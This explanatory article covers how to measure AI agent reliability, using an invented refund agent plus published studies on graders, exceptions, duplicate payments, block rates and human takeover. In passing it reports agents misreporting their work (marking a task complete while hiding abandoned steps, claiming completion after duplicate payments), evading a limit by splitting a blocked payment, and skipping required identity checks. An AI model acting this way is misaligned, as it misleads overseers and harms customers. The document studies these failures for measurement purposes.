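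The graders in that test included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old models. Yang and colleagues got better results from a grader built on GPT-6 Astra, which checks each claim in an agent's report against the log and cites evidence for its verdict. It had a macro-F1 score of 93%, a measure that combines how many of the faithful and unfaithful reports a grader finds with how often its verdicts are right. The same model scored about 13 points lower when asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. This task differed from Advani's, since an agent can report a failed task accurately. But the gap between the two methods' scores suggests that a retailer should tell its grader what to check and give it the policy and the payment record as well as the conversation.

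### Correcting the grader's pass rate

Even a good grader's pass rate is a biased estimate of how many runs were correct. The bias depends on two properties of the grader. Sensitivity is the share of correct runs that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong runs that it fails. The runs it passes are a mixture of correct runs and wrong runs that it missed:

```
observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)
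```

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

```
true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula for model graders. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and researchers have long used it to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

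Suppose the invented retailer's grader passes 98% of correct runs and 40% of wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 0.98 and its specificity is 0.60. It passes 93% of the 9,400 claimed completions. The true rate is then (0.93 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.53 / 0.58, or about 91.4%. The numbers behind it look like this:

| Claimed completions (invented, estimated) | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
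|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8,418 | 172 | 8,590 |
| Wrong | 324 | 486 | 810 |
| Total | 8,742 | 658 | 9,400 |

About 810 of the invented agent's claimed completions are therefore wrong. If none of those runs logged an exception or involved a takeover, all 810 are silent failures. Verified completion is about 8,590 of the 10,000 requests, or 85.9%, instead of the 94% the agent claimed. This estimate covers the whole week and doesn't identify which runs were wrong. The grader passed 324 of the 810.

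The direction of the bias depends on the agent's accuracy. With this grader, the raw pass rate is too high when fewer than about 95% of completions are correct, because the wrong runs the grader passes outnumber the correct runs it fails. Above that point, the raw rate is too low. If 99% of completions were correct, the grader would pass only 97.4%.

### How the correction widens the margin of error

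The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues give a formula for its variance, from which the usual 95% margin follows:

```
margin = 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n
                   + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/w
                   + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/c ]
         ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

Here p is the observed pass rate among n graded runs, and t is the corrected rate. People used c correct runs and w wrong runs to measure the grader's errors.

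In the invented week, the observed 93% has a margin of error of only 0.5 points, because the grader judged 9,400 runs. Dividing by 0.58 raises the margin to 0.9 points. Uncertainty about the grader's error rates adds much more. If staff measured those rates on 200 random claimed completions, they would find about 183 correct runs and only 17 wrong ones. The corrected rate would then be 91.4% plus or minus 4.8 points, which means between about 360 and 1,260 silent failures.

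The retailer could instead estimate the rate directly from the same 200 checked runs, with a margin of 3.9 points, so for a single week this correction makes the estimate worse. The grader is more useful for following changes over time, because the retailer can apply the same measured error rates to later weeks without reviewing another 200 runs each time. It also helps staff find mistakes, since about three-quarters of the 658 runs it marks as failed are wrong.

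*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a method that combines human checks with the grader's verdicts. It starts with the pass rate that people found in the checked sample, then adds the difference between the grader's pass rates on all runs and on that sample, scaled by a weight chosen to reduce the variance. The paper also describes a problem with the simpler correction, which becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1. At exactly 1, the grader passes right and wrong runs equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about correctness and the formula divides by zero.

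### Measuring the grader on live runs

The correction is accurate only if the grader's error rates are, so staff have to measure them on the runs it will grade. Suppose the invented retailer measured its grader on pre-release tests, where the wrong refunds were obvious and the grader caught 90% of them. Using 0.90 for specificity gives a true rate of 94.3% and about 530 silent failures, around 280 too few. Small errors in sensitivity matter even more, because most runs are correct. If the grader actually passes 96% of correct runs instead of 98%, the estimate falls from 810 silent failures to about 500.

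The checked sample has to include runs that the grader passed. If staff reviewed only the 658 failures, they would miss all 324 wrong runs among the passes and could not estimate specificity. The number of runs they need to check depends on how precise an estimate the retailer wants.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction. It had GPT-5.4 decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and tested the model on 164 pairs with known answers. The model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. The study then used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, with margins that allowed for uncertainty in both rates. One limitation it lists is that the correction assumes the same error rates across all those pairs.

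That assumption is less likely to hold for a live agent. An update may make the agent's messages more convincing without making its refunds more accurate, and the grader may then pass more wrong runs. The retailer should measure the grader's error rates again after any change to the agent, the grader or the refund policy. A corrected rate above 100% is a sign that the error rates are out of date. With the invented grader, this would happen if it passed more than 98% of the runs.

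### Partial completion and forbidden steps

The grader's verdict depends on what counts as a correct run. Suppose a refund task has five requirements: identify the customer, apply the policy, pay the right amount, update the order and tell the customer. One agent meets four of the five in every run, while another meets all five in 80% of runs and none in the rest. Both score 80% if the retailer averages the requirements met, but the first agent never completes the task. The retailer can distinguish them by recording each requirement separately and counting a run as a verified completion only if it meets all five.

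The choice of measure can also change how large a decline looks. In one comparison in *BABA-Bench*, the model Muse Spark's outcome completion rate fell by 8.5 points, while its strict-pass rate fell by 27 points. An agent's report can also hide unfinished work. In an example from *AgentDecept*, an agent working on a Spotify task made the additions the user wanted but abandoned the removals, then marked the task as complete and mentioned only the additions. A grader that compared only the report with the agent's actions would find every statement true, so it also needs the original request to detect the missing removals.

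Partial work is harder to define when the agent's task is to be thorough. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file. Of the runs that passed this test for every file, 18% had still read less than half of the lines.

A run can also meet every requirement and still break a rule, as Sharma and colleagues found. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that makes the right booking change but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. The caller was the real customer, so no harm followed, but anyone who guessed a reference could have changed a booking the same way. Advani reports that Cao and colleagues (2026) found procedural violations in between 27% and 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench.

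A correct refund issued without the identity check still counts as a verified completion, because verification concerns the result. The retailer therefore needs a separate rate for compliance. Suppose the hypothetical agent skipped the identity check in 5% of its 8,590 correct completions. About 430 customers then got the right refund through a process that could also have paid an impostor, and 81.6% of the 10,000 requests ended in a correct result reached by permitted steps.

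### Consistency over repeated attempts

A completion rate of 85.9% could mean that the invented agent always fails on certain kinds of request, or that it fails on any request about one time in seven. The measure pass^k ("pass to the power k") distinguishes these cases. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits work where someone can pick the best of several drafts. It does not suit a refund agent, because a wrong payment goes out before anyone can choose a better attempt.

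Two more invented agents are each tested on ten requests. Agent A always handles the same eight correctly and always fails on the other two. Agent B has an 80% chance of success each time it attempts any of the requests, independent of its other attempts.

| Measure (invented agents) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 80% | 80% |
| pass^4 | 80% | 41% |
| pass@4 | 80% | 99.8% |

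Agent B's pass^4 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. Agent A is easier to manage, because the retailer can find the two kinds of request the agent can't handle and send them to people. Nobody knows an agent's exact chance of success, so testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n attempts. If an agent succeeds in four attempts out of five, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

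The retailer can't measure pass^k directly from live telemetry, because each customer's request normally runs only once. It would have to replay old requests in a copy of its systems where the payment tool moves no money. Replaying 100 requests five times each would add 500 runs, or 5% of the hypothetical agent's weekly volume.

### Reliability as more than a success rate

In the paper whose τ-bench selection is mentioned above, Rabanser and colleagues argue that success rates leave out much of what makes an agent dependable. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve measures. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and a revised version for the ICML conference covers 15 models.

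| Dimension | What it concerns | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated attempts under the same conditions | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Changes in conditions | Tool faults, altered data formats and interfaces, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
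| Safety | Broken rules and their consequences | Compliance, severity of harm |

Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The invented agent A would score 1 and agent B 0.36. Calibration measures whether an agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time, and discrimination measures whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The Brier score combines the two by averaging the squared gap between confidence and result.

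The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a high average.

They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 26 corrected τ-bench tasks and on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted each task five times. In further tests, they reworded each instruction five ways, changed the format of tools and data, and made tools fail with 20% probability. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

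Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across attempts but took them in different orders. Most handled tool faults and altered formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded. Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench. Recent models also broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

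Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, so improving accuracy may not be enough to make agents reliable. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but say that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. Their evidence is limited because they used two benchmarks with one software set-up for each, a language model judged the safety violations, and the weights in the overall score are a matter of choice. They also set temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero where they could, so agents running at higher settings may be less consistent than these results suggest. The revision corrects a mistake in how the earlier version calculated outcome consistency, so anyone comparing scores needs to know which version they come from.

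## Counting exceptions and reading their rate

Agents often run into errors but recover from most of them, so an exception rate is not a failure rate. To interpret the rate, an organisation needs to know what kinds of errors occurred, what the agent did next and how many runs ended as a result.

### Types of exception

The log should record where each exception came from, because the origin determines who can fix it and whether trying again makes sense.

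| Origin | Example (invented refund agent) | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Tool or network failure | The payment system does not reply within 30 seconds | Check whether the payment went through before retrying |
| Malformed call | The agent leaves out the currency | Correct the call and send it again |
| Missing permission | The agent's account cannot open business customers' orders | Hand the case to someone with access |
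| Blocked action | A rule stops the agent from changing a customer's bank details | Ask for approval |
| Exhausted time or budget | The run reaches its limit of 60 steps | Stop and hand over a summary |
| Repeated loop | The agent searches for the same order five times | Try something else or hand over |
| Conflict between instructions | One policy page allows 30 days for returns and another allows 60 | Ask the owner of the policy |
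| Case outside the agent's remit | The customer reports an injury | Hand over to a person |

Software can log only some of these automatically. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, identifies timeouts, step limits and overlong conversations mainly from software signals, but has to examine the trace to find reasoning errors and invalid tool calls. A conflict between instructions produces no error code. The invented retailer would see it only if the agent had a way to report it, such as a handover tool that requires a reason.

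Suppliers may also classify the same event differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) puts loops under control flow, while a taxonomy from Meta puts them under reasoning problems. The mix of errors depends on the tools too. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), missing files or paths caused 59.5% of failed calls to file tools, while faulty commands or scripts caused 53.3% of command-line failures. All failures in tools for messaging and saved application data were runtime errors in the tools themselves.

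### Which failures end runs

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of failures drawn from failed runs in retail customer service, cloud incident diagnosis, and web and file tasks. Three researchers read traces step by step and described every failure. They merged similar descriptions into categories until new traces stopped producing new kinds of failure. To check that the categories worked elsewhere, they applied the finished set unchanged to 45 failed runs from other agent systems, which brought the total to 170. For each run they also labelled the critical failure, the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. On 30 runs that all three labelled separately, their average agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labelling all 170 runs took 62.5 hours.

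The counts below combine the percentages that Barke and colleagues give for each group of tasks. They add up to 169 because the published percentages leave one run unaccounted for.

| Critical failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Misread a tool's output | 52 |
| Did not follow instructions or the plan | 41 |
| Lacked information about what the user wanted | 21 |
| Invented, changed or left out information | 17 |
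| Misunderstood the user's goal | 13 |
| Met a safety rule or access restriction | 10 |
| Could not connect to a tool | 8 |
| Had no tool for the request | 6 |
| Made a malformed call | 1 |

Only the safety rules, connection failures and malformed calls would reliably produce an error in the log, and together they account for 19 runs, or 11%. Most of the others could pass as normal steps. An agent that misreads a delivery date, for example, has made a successful tool call. So the retailer can't learn why runs fail just by counting errors. The sample doesn't show how common each failure is in live work, because it contains only failed runs, mostly from benchmarks, and the retail runs used GPT-4o, an old model.

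In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied live runs of a coding agent that thousands of developers use at Meta. They read hundreds of runs that developers marked with a "dislike", grouped the problems, and had a language model look for the same problems in about 42,800 runs. The model found at least one problem in 29.2% of those runs. The agent did not follow instructions in 15.95% of runs, repeatedly failed to use a tool in 14.02%, made changes nobody had asked for in 6.62% and got stuck in a loop in 5.21%. These figures overlap because one run can have several problems, and they are estimates because the team accepted classifiers that were right in at least 80% of the cases they flagged. Since the categories came from disliked runs, they would miss problems that developers never noticed.

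### From detection to recovery or stopping

An exception begins when software detects it, through an error code, an expired timer or a rule. Someone has to write a rule to detect loops, because each call in a loop may succeed. Nanda and colleagues treat three or more similar tool calls in a row as one sign of a loop.

The agent or its software may then retry. Retrying suits temporary faults, such as a busy server, but a malformed call will fail again unless the agent corrects it. Whether it can depends largely on the error message. *LH-Bench* (2026) found 590 errors in 96 runs by agents that turned designs into websites, and the agents corrected 70.3% of them. They recovered from more than 85% of errors with precise messages, such as compiler errors, but from only 17% of errors with ambiguous signals about configuration. "Currency missing" is therefore a more useful reply from a payment tool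 than "request failed".

If retrying doesn't work, the agent can look for an alternative route. The invented refund agent might search by email address when an order number returns nothing. It should not look for another route when a rule has blocked an action. If a rule stops it from paying $150 and it sends two payments of $75 instead, the log may show a recovered exception when the agent has evaded a limit.

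Some exceptions need outside help. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends attempting recovery before escalating, for example by restarting from the faulty step or giving the agent guidance, and logging both the error and the result. Meta's system attempts recovery with a second model that reads the trace every few steps and inserts advice. Nanda and colleagues report recovery in 91% of runs that needed one piece of advice and 79% of those that needed several. A language model judged recovery by whether the problem returned within the next 15 steps and whether the agent made progress, so a run counted as recovered could still have failed its task.

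An agent may also carry on without fixing the error. *StateMirror* (2026) studied coding agents that called files, modules or other items that did not exist. In 30.3% of these episodes, the agent never retried the call, went on for a median of 18 more steps and failed the task. The error that caused the failure could be far from the end of the run, so if the retailer blamed the last exception in the trace for each failure, it would often fix the wrong thing.

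### How a retry can pay a customer twice

Suppose the example agent asks the payment system to refund $40. The payment system issues the refund, but its reply gets lost. After 30 seconds the agent's software logs a timeout, and the agent sends the request again. The payment system treats this as a new refund, so the customer receives $80 in total. The trace shows one timeout followed by one successful payment, which looks like a normal recovery.

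A timeout shows only that no reply arrived. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes software that checks whether an action took effect before repeating it. The check can return "yes", "no" or "unknown". The "unknown" result is needed because some systems take time to show a recent change.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well agents handle this uncertainty. He simulated six services, including billing, email and social media, and made requests fail in different ways. A program compared the agents' work with a ledger of everything that had taken effect. The study covered 25,930 runs and nine models. The table gives the results for the six strongest models when told to perform every action exactly once.

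| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It was still in progress and took effect later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

When the reply was lost, the agents looked up the result, found it and did not retry, but when the request was still in progress, they looked too early, found nothing and sent it again. Li introduced these faults on purpose, so the results don't show how often live agents duplicate actions.

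Li proves that checking cannot solve this problem unless the longest possible delay is known. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check returns the same result as if the request had never arrived, so an agent that would retry in one case will also retry in the other. In a test with delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a policy of waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

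When an action took effect despite an apparent fault, agents duplicated it in 13% of runs if they had no way to check the result, compared with 28% if they could look up an immediately updated record. Without a way to check, they asked a person for help 87% of the time.

In 90% of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The invented retailer could search its payment ledger for orders with more than one refund. This would also find duplicates caused by the network delivering a request twice, which raise no exception and can be silent failures.

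### How unique request keys prevent duplicates

An idempotency key is a unique code that identifies one intended action. The agent's software creates the key before the first attempt and sends it with that attempt and every retry. The payment system stores the key with the result. If it receives the key again, it returns the original result and makes no new payment. This works even if the first request is still in progress or the network delivers it twice.

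Li let agents attach a key to every action that could otherwise create a duplicate, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Every remaining duplicate came from an agent that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when it retried. When software rather than the model attached the keys, 99% of runs completed every action exactly once.

The key has to stay the same across retries but differ between separate refunds. Mansoor and colleagues calculate theirs from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a time period. If software recalculated such a key for each attempt, the key could change when a new period began or when the model reworded the reason for the refund. The invented retailer could avoid this by giving each approved refund its own number and using that as the key. A customer who returned two $40 items from one order would then get two refunds,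 and retrying either one would not pay the customer again.

### Three exception rates

Suppose each step of the invented agent has a 1% chance of an exception, independent of the other steps. With 30 steps in a run, the chance of at least one exception is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. The agent's 10,000 weekly runs produce three different rates.

| Rate (invented figures) | Calculation | Result | What it helps to find |
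|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions per step | 3,000 ÷ 300,000 | 1% | An unreliable tool or step |
| Runs with at least one exception | 2,603 ÷ 10,000 | 26% | How much of the work depends on error handling |
| Runs ended by an exception | 250 ÷ 10,000 | 2.5% | Customers whose requests stopped partway |

Of the 2,603 affected runs, 2,353 (about 90%) continued past their exceptions and recovered. A run counts as recovered here if it did not end on an error, even if a person took over. If exceptions had led to all 350 handovers in the invented week, 77% of affected runs would have recovered without a person taking over.

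The exception rate per step depends on which tools the agent uses. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking work, 11% of command-line calls failed, compared with 0.3% of file operations. An agent that started using the command line more often would have a higher overall rate even if neither tool became less reliable. Error rates in the same benchmark ranged from 2.3% to 12% across models, and the agents recovered from most errors.

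Studies disagree about whether errors are associated with task failure. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found similar error rates in successful and failed tasks, while *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found that, for most models, more tool errors were associated with lower success. An organisation should check this for its own agent before treating a rise in exceptions as a sign that completion has fallen.

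### What changes when errors are correlated

The 26% figure assumes that one error doesn't make another more likely. But an agent that misunderstands a tool may call it incorrectly several times. Suppose the invented agent's 3,000 exceptions came in groups of six, each group in a different run. The rate per step would still be 1%, but only 500 runs, or 5%, would have an exception. If 250 runs still ended on an exception, half of the affected runs would recover instead of nine in ten. The retailer should therefore count affected runs in the log instead of calculating the number from the rate per step.

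Errors can also affect many runs at once. Datadog reports in *State of AI Engineering 2026* that around 5% of its customers' requests to AI models fail in production, and that capacity limits cause nearly 60% of those failures. If each of the 15 model calls in a hypothetical refund run had an independent 5% chance of failing, 54% of runs would have at least one failure. But a provider with too little capacity will reject many requests in the same few minutes, so the failures would probably affect fewer runs. Retries would also help less. Three independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of failing, would all fail about once in 8,000 times, but during an outage they may all fail almost every time.

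Correlation also makes a weekly rate less precise. Li adjusts for it with an effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision:

```
effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)
```

Here n is the number of runs, m is the average number in a group and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. If the invented agent's runs are grouped by hour, m is about 60. With a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 runs provide as much information as about 1,450 independent ones. The margin of error for the 2.5% rate grows from 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, so an apparently clear increase may come from one bad hour.

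### When a rising rate is good news and a falling one is bad

An exception rate depends on both the agent and the software that detects its errors. If the invented retailer adds a check that compares every refund with the payment ledger, missing payments that used to go unnoticed will count as exceptions. The rate will rise even though the agent makes no more mistakes than before. Shortening a timeout from 30 seconds to 10 also raises the rate, but only because replies that take between 10 and 30 seconds now count as errors.

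A falling exception rate may mean that software is hiding errors. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and an OpenAI toolkit that turns a tool's exception into a message for the model. Both can help an agent recover, but the retailer may undercount errors if it logs only the final attempt or only exceptions that reach its own software. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of failing and the software retries once without logging the first failure, the recorded rate is 0.25%.

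Hidden retries can also make the agent's work worse. When Li set software to retry up to three times after timeouts, server errors and rate limits, without telling the model, the share of runs that completed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A retailer that tracked only its exception rate might have seen the change as an improvement. Staff may also have reasons to keep the recorded rate low.

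The retailer can test its detection by making 100 calls fail on purpose in a copy of its systems and counting how many appear in the log. If an update raises the number logged from 60 to 90, the recorded rate for similar errors should rise by about half even if the agent hasn't changed. The retailer can also compare two versions of the agent over the same period with the same logging, so that a change in detection between periods can't explain any difference. Nanda and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Meta's advice system and found that 5.07% of tool calls failed with the system and 5.29% without it.

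### What a block rate leaves out

Blocked actions are especially hard to interpret because a block may prevent a mistake or needlessly obstruct the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look harmful. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer story published by Anthropic, reports that a team at the software company Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. The article presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and does not hold up legitimate work.

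The 10% figure can't support either conclusion without a count of how many blocks were correct. Two hypothetical classifiers, each used in 1,000 sessions, could have the same block rate but very different results. For simplicity, each session has at most one blocked or harmful action.

| Result (invented figures) | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a block | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful actions blocked | 90 | 10 |
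| Harmless actions blocked | 10 | 90 |
| Harmful actions allowed | 5 | 60 |

Classifier A stops 90 of 95 harmful actions, while classifier B stops 10 of 70 and mostly interrupts legitimate work. Vorwerck quotes a Gusto engineer who thought the blocks he encountered were reasonable, but his experience doesn't provide the missing counts. Staff would have to review a sample of blocked actions to estimate how many were harmful, and a sample of allowed actions to find what the classifier missed.

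The figure also counts sessions, not actions, so a session with ten blocks counts the same as a session with one. If every session contained 100 actions and each affected session had one block, the classifier would have blocked only 0.1% of actions. The figure also doesn't show what happened after a block, such as whether the agent found a safer method, gave up or reached the same result another way.

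A change in the block rate is just as ambiguous. The rate could fall because the agent attempts fewer harmful actions, the classifier misses more of them, or someone has relaxed the classifier's rules. Vorwerck reports that some teams at another company, Garner Health, adjusted the classifier to be more or less permissive. An organisation that compares block rates over time should therefore log each block with the version of the rules that applied and the verdict of anyone who later reviewed it.

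## Recording human takeover and working out what it means

A person may step into a run because an action was blocked, because the agent asked for help, or because a customer refused to deal with the agent and asked for a person. Takeover rates are hard to interpret partly because they combine these events, and partly because they leave out runs in which somebody should have stepped in but did not.

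### Who or what starts an intervention

The log should record whether the agent, a person or a rule started each intervention, because the three counts change for different reasons.

| Started by | Example (invented refund agent) | What a rise could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It can't tell which of two orders the customer means and asks an employee | Harder requests, unclear policies or a more cautious agent |
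| A person | A customer asks for a human, or an employee notices a wrong amount and stops the payment | More mistakes, or people watching more closely |
| A rule | The request is for more than $100, so the software waits for an employee | More large requests, or a lower limit |

Any of these can lead to a takeover, but an employee who only tells the agent which order the customer means has not taken over.

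When one trigger leads to another, the log should keep the first. If a rule blocks a payment and the agent asks an employee what to do, logging this as the agent's request would make the agent look better at recognising its limits than it is. The log should also record the version of the rule. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the agent can't make progress after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. If Anthropic raised either number, interventions would fall even if the agent behaved as before.

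If the software did not log what triggered a takeover, analysts may be unable to work it out later. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch used Claude Code telemetry to study how closely people supervise long runs, but could not distinguish people who interrupted the agent from those who gave it more context.

In the invented week, 190 of the 350 takeovers began when the agent asked for help, 110 when a rule triggered one, and 50 when a customer or employee wanted a person to handle the case.

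### What to log about each takeover

The entries below describe one invented takeover, in which a customer wants to return a jacket after 45 days.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent asked for help because one policy page allows 30 days for returns and another allows 60 |
| Agent's state | Step 14, order found, no payment sent, refusal drafted |
| What the person saw | The customer's message, the agent's summary and both policy pages |
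| Response time | 6 minutes in the queue, then 2 minutes to decide |
| What changed | An $85 refund instead of a refusal |
| Outcome | Payment confirmed in the ledger, no further contact within 30 days |
| Whether the takeover was needed | Yes: in a replay without help, the agent refused the refund in four of five attempts |

The agent's state should include any action still in progress. If the agent's refund request timed out just before the handover, an employee who then refunds the customer by hand may pay them twice.

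A record of what the employee saw helps a reviewer distinguish bad judgement from bad information. If the agent had shown her only the 30-day page, she would probably have refused the refund too, and the retailer would need to fix the handover screen rather than retrain her. Response time should be split into the time a case waits for someone to pick it up and the time that person takes to decide. A long wait suggests that too few people are available, while a slow decision suggests a hard case or a poor summary.

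The retailer also has to verify the outcome of a takeover, the same way it verifies the agent's own work. Otherwise it would have to assume that the employee was always right and count every disagreement as a mistake by the agent.

Zhong and Zhu would add three fields for software agents: whether the intervention was avoidable, how much of a burden it was, and which gap in the agent's supporting software it filled. When a person has to tell a coding agent which file to inspect, for example, the supporting software has failed to supply the right context. They propose dividing the number of interventions that fill such gaps by the number of runs. The result can exceed 1, because one run may have several such interventions. They tried the log on only one small task, so a normal value isn't yet known. Recording the gap is still useful for finding easy repairs. If conflicting return periods caused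 40 of the invented retailer's 350 takeovers, correcting one policy page might prevent them all without any change to the agent.

### Needed takeovers and missed ones

A takeover was needed if the agent, left alone, would have produced a wrong result or broken a rule. The retailer can't observe this directly because a person stepped in, but it can estimate it by replaying the request several times in a copy of its systems and letting the agent finish without help. If the agent gets the request right in four attempts out of five, the takeover counts as one-fifth needed. The retailer can add up these fractions to estimate how many takeovers were needed.

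Replays are a poor way to judge takeovers that guard against rare but expensive mistakes. Even if the agent handled 98% of refunds above $100 correctly, the retailer might still want a person to decide them because mistakes on the other 2% would cost so much. Those takeovers should carry a separate label, so that nobody removes the $100 limit just because most of them proved unnecessary.

Suppose the retailer finds that 210 of its 350 takeovers (60%) were needed. These were 100 of the 190 that the agent requested (53%), 70 of the 110 that a rule started (64%), and 40 of the 50 that a customer or employee started (80%). The 140 that weren't needed took staff time without changing any result.

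The retailer also has to count the runs that needed a takeover and didn't get one. The corrected grader estimate is that 810 of the runs the agent claimed to have completed were wrong, and nobody took over any of them. Excluding the 250 runs that stopped on an error, 210 + 810 = 1,020 runs needed a person, and people took over 210 of them, or 21%.

That percentage is rough because it depends on the estimate of 810, which has a range of about 360 to 1,260. Across that range, people took over between 14% and 37% of the runs that needed it, so even at the higher figure most of those runs never got a person.

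The takeover rate alone would not show whether this was improving. The number of runs people take over could fall from 350 to 250 the following week in at least two ways.

| Invented figures | First week | Next week, version A | Next week, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 350 | 250 | 250 |
| Needed takeovers | 210 | 210 | 150 |
| Wrong runs that nobody took over | 810 | 810 | 870 |
| Share of takeovers that were needed | 60% | 84% | 60% |
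| Share of runs needing a person that got one | 21% | 21% | 15% |

In version A, the retailer has eliminated 100 unnecessary takeovers. In version B, 60 customers who would have got help from an employee got a wrong result from the agent instead. The takeover rate is 2.5% in both. The retailer can tell the two versions apart by replaying the takeovers, since 84% were needed in version A and 60% in version B. It can also check completed runs, which include the 60 extra mistakes in version B.

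People can also take over without the log recording it. A customer who gives up on the refund agent may phone the shop, and the trace will show only that the conversation ended. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those where the user appeared to be a novice failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Some of the users whose sessions failed may have finished the work another way, without interrupting the agent.

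### How often people interrupt Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions, which it measured in turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API, but could examine each only in isolation.

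Users who had completed around 10 Claude Code sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also more often let the agent run without approving any individual action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Anthropic explains the two trends, which seem to conflict, as a change in how people supervise. New users who approve every action in advance have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also mentions other possible causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and because the product asked for approval by default at the time, some of the change may just be people discovering the settings.

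The comparison may also reflect who the experienced users are. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Users that active may have supervised the agent differently from the start. To show that experience changes behaviour, Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time.

The interruption rates also look small because they are measured per turn, and turns are short. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's later study of expertise. If interruptions were independent, a rate of 5% per turn would mean at least one interruption in 19% of four-turn sessions, and a rate of 9% would mean at least one in 31%.

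Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for 500,000 completed turns.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
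| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

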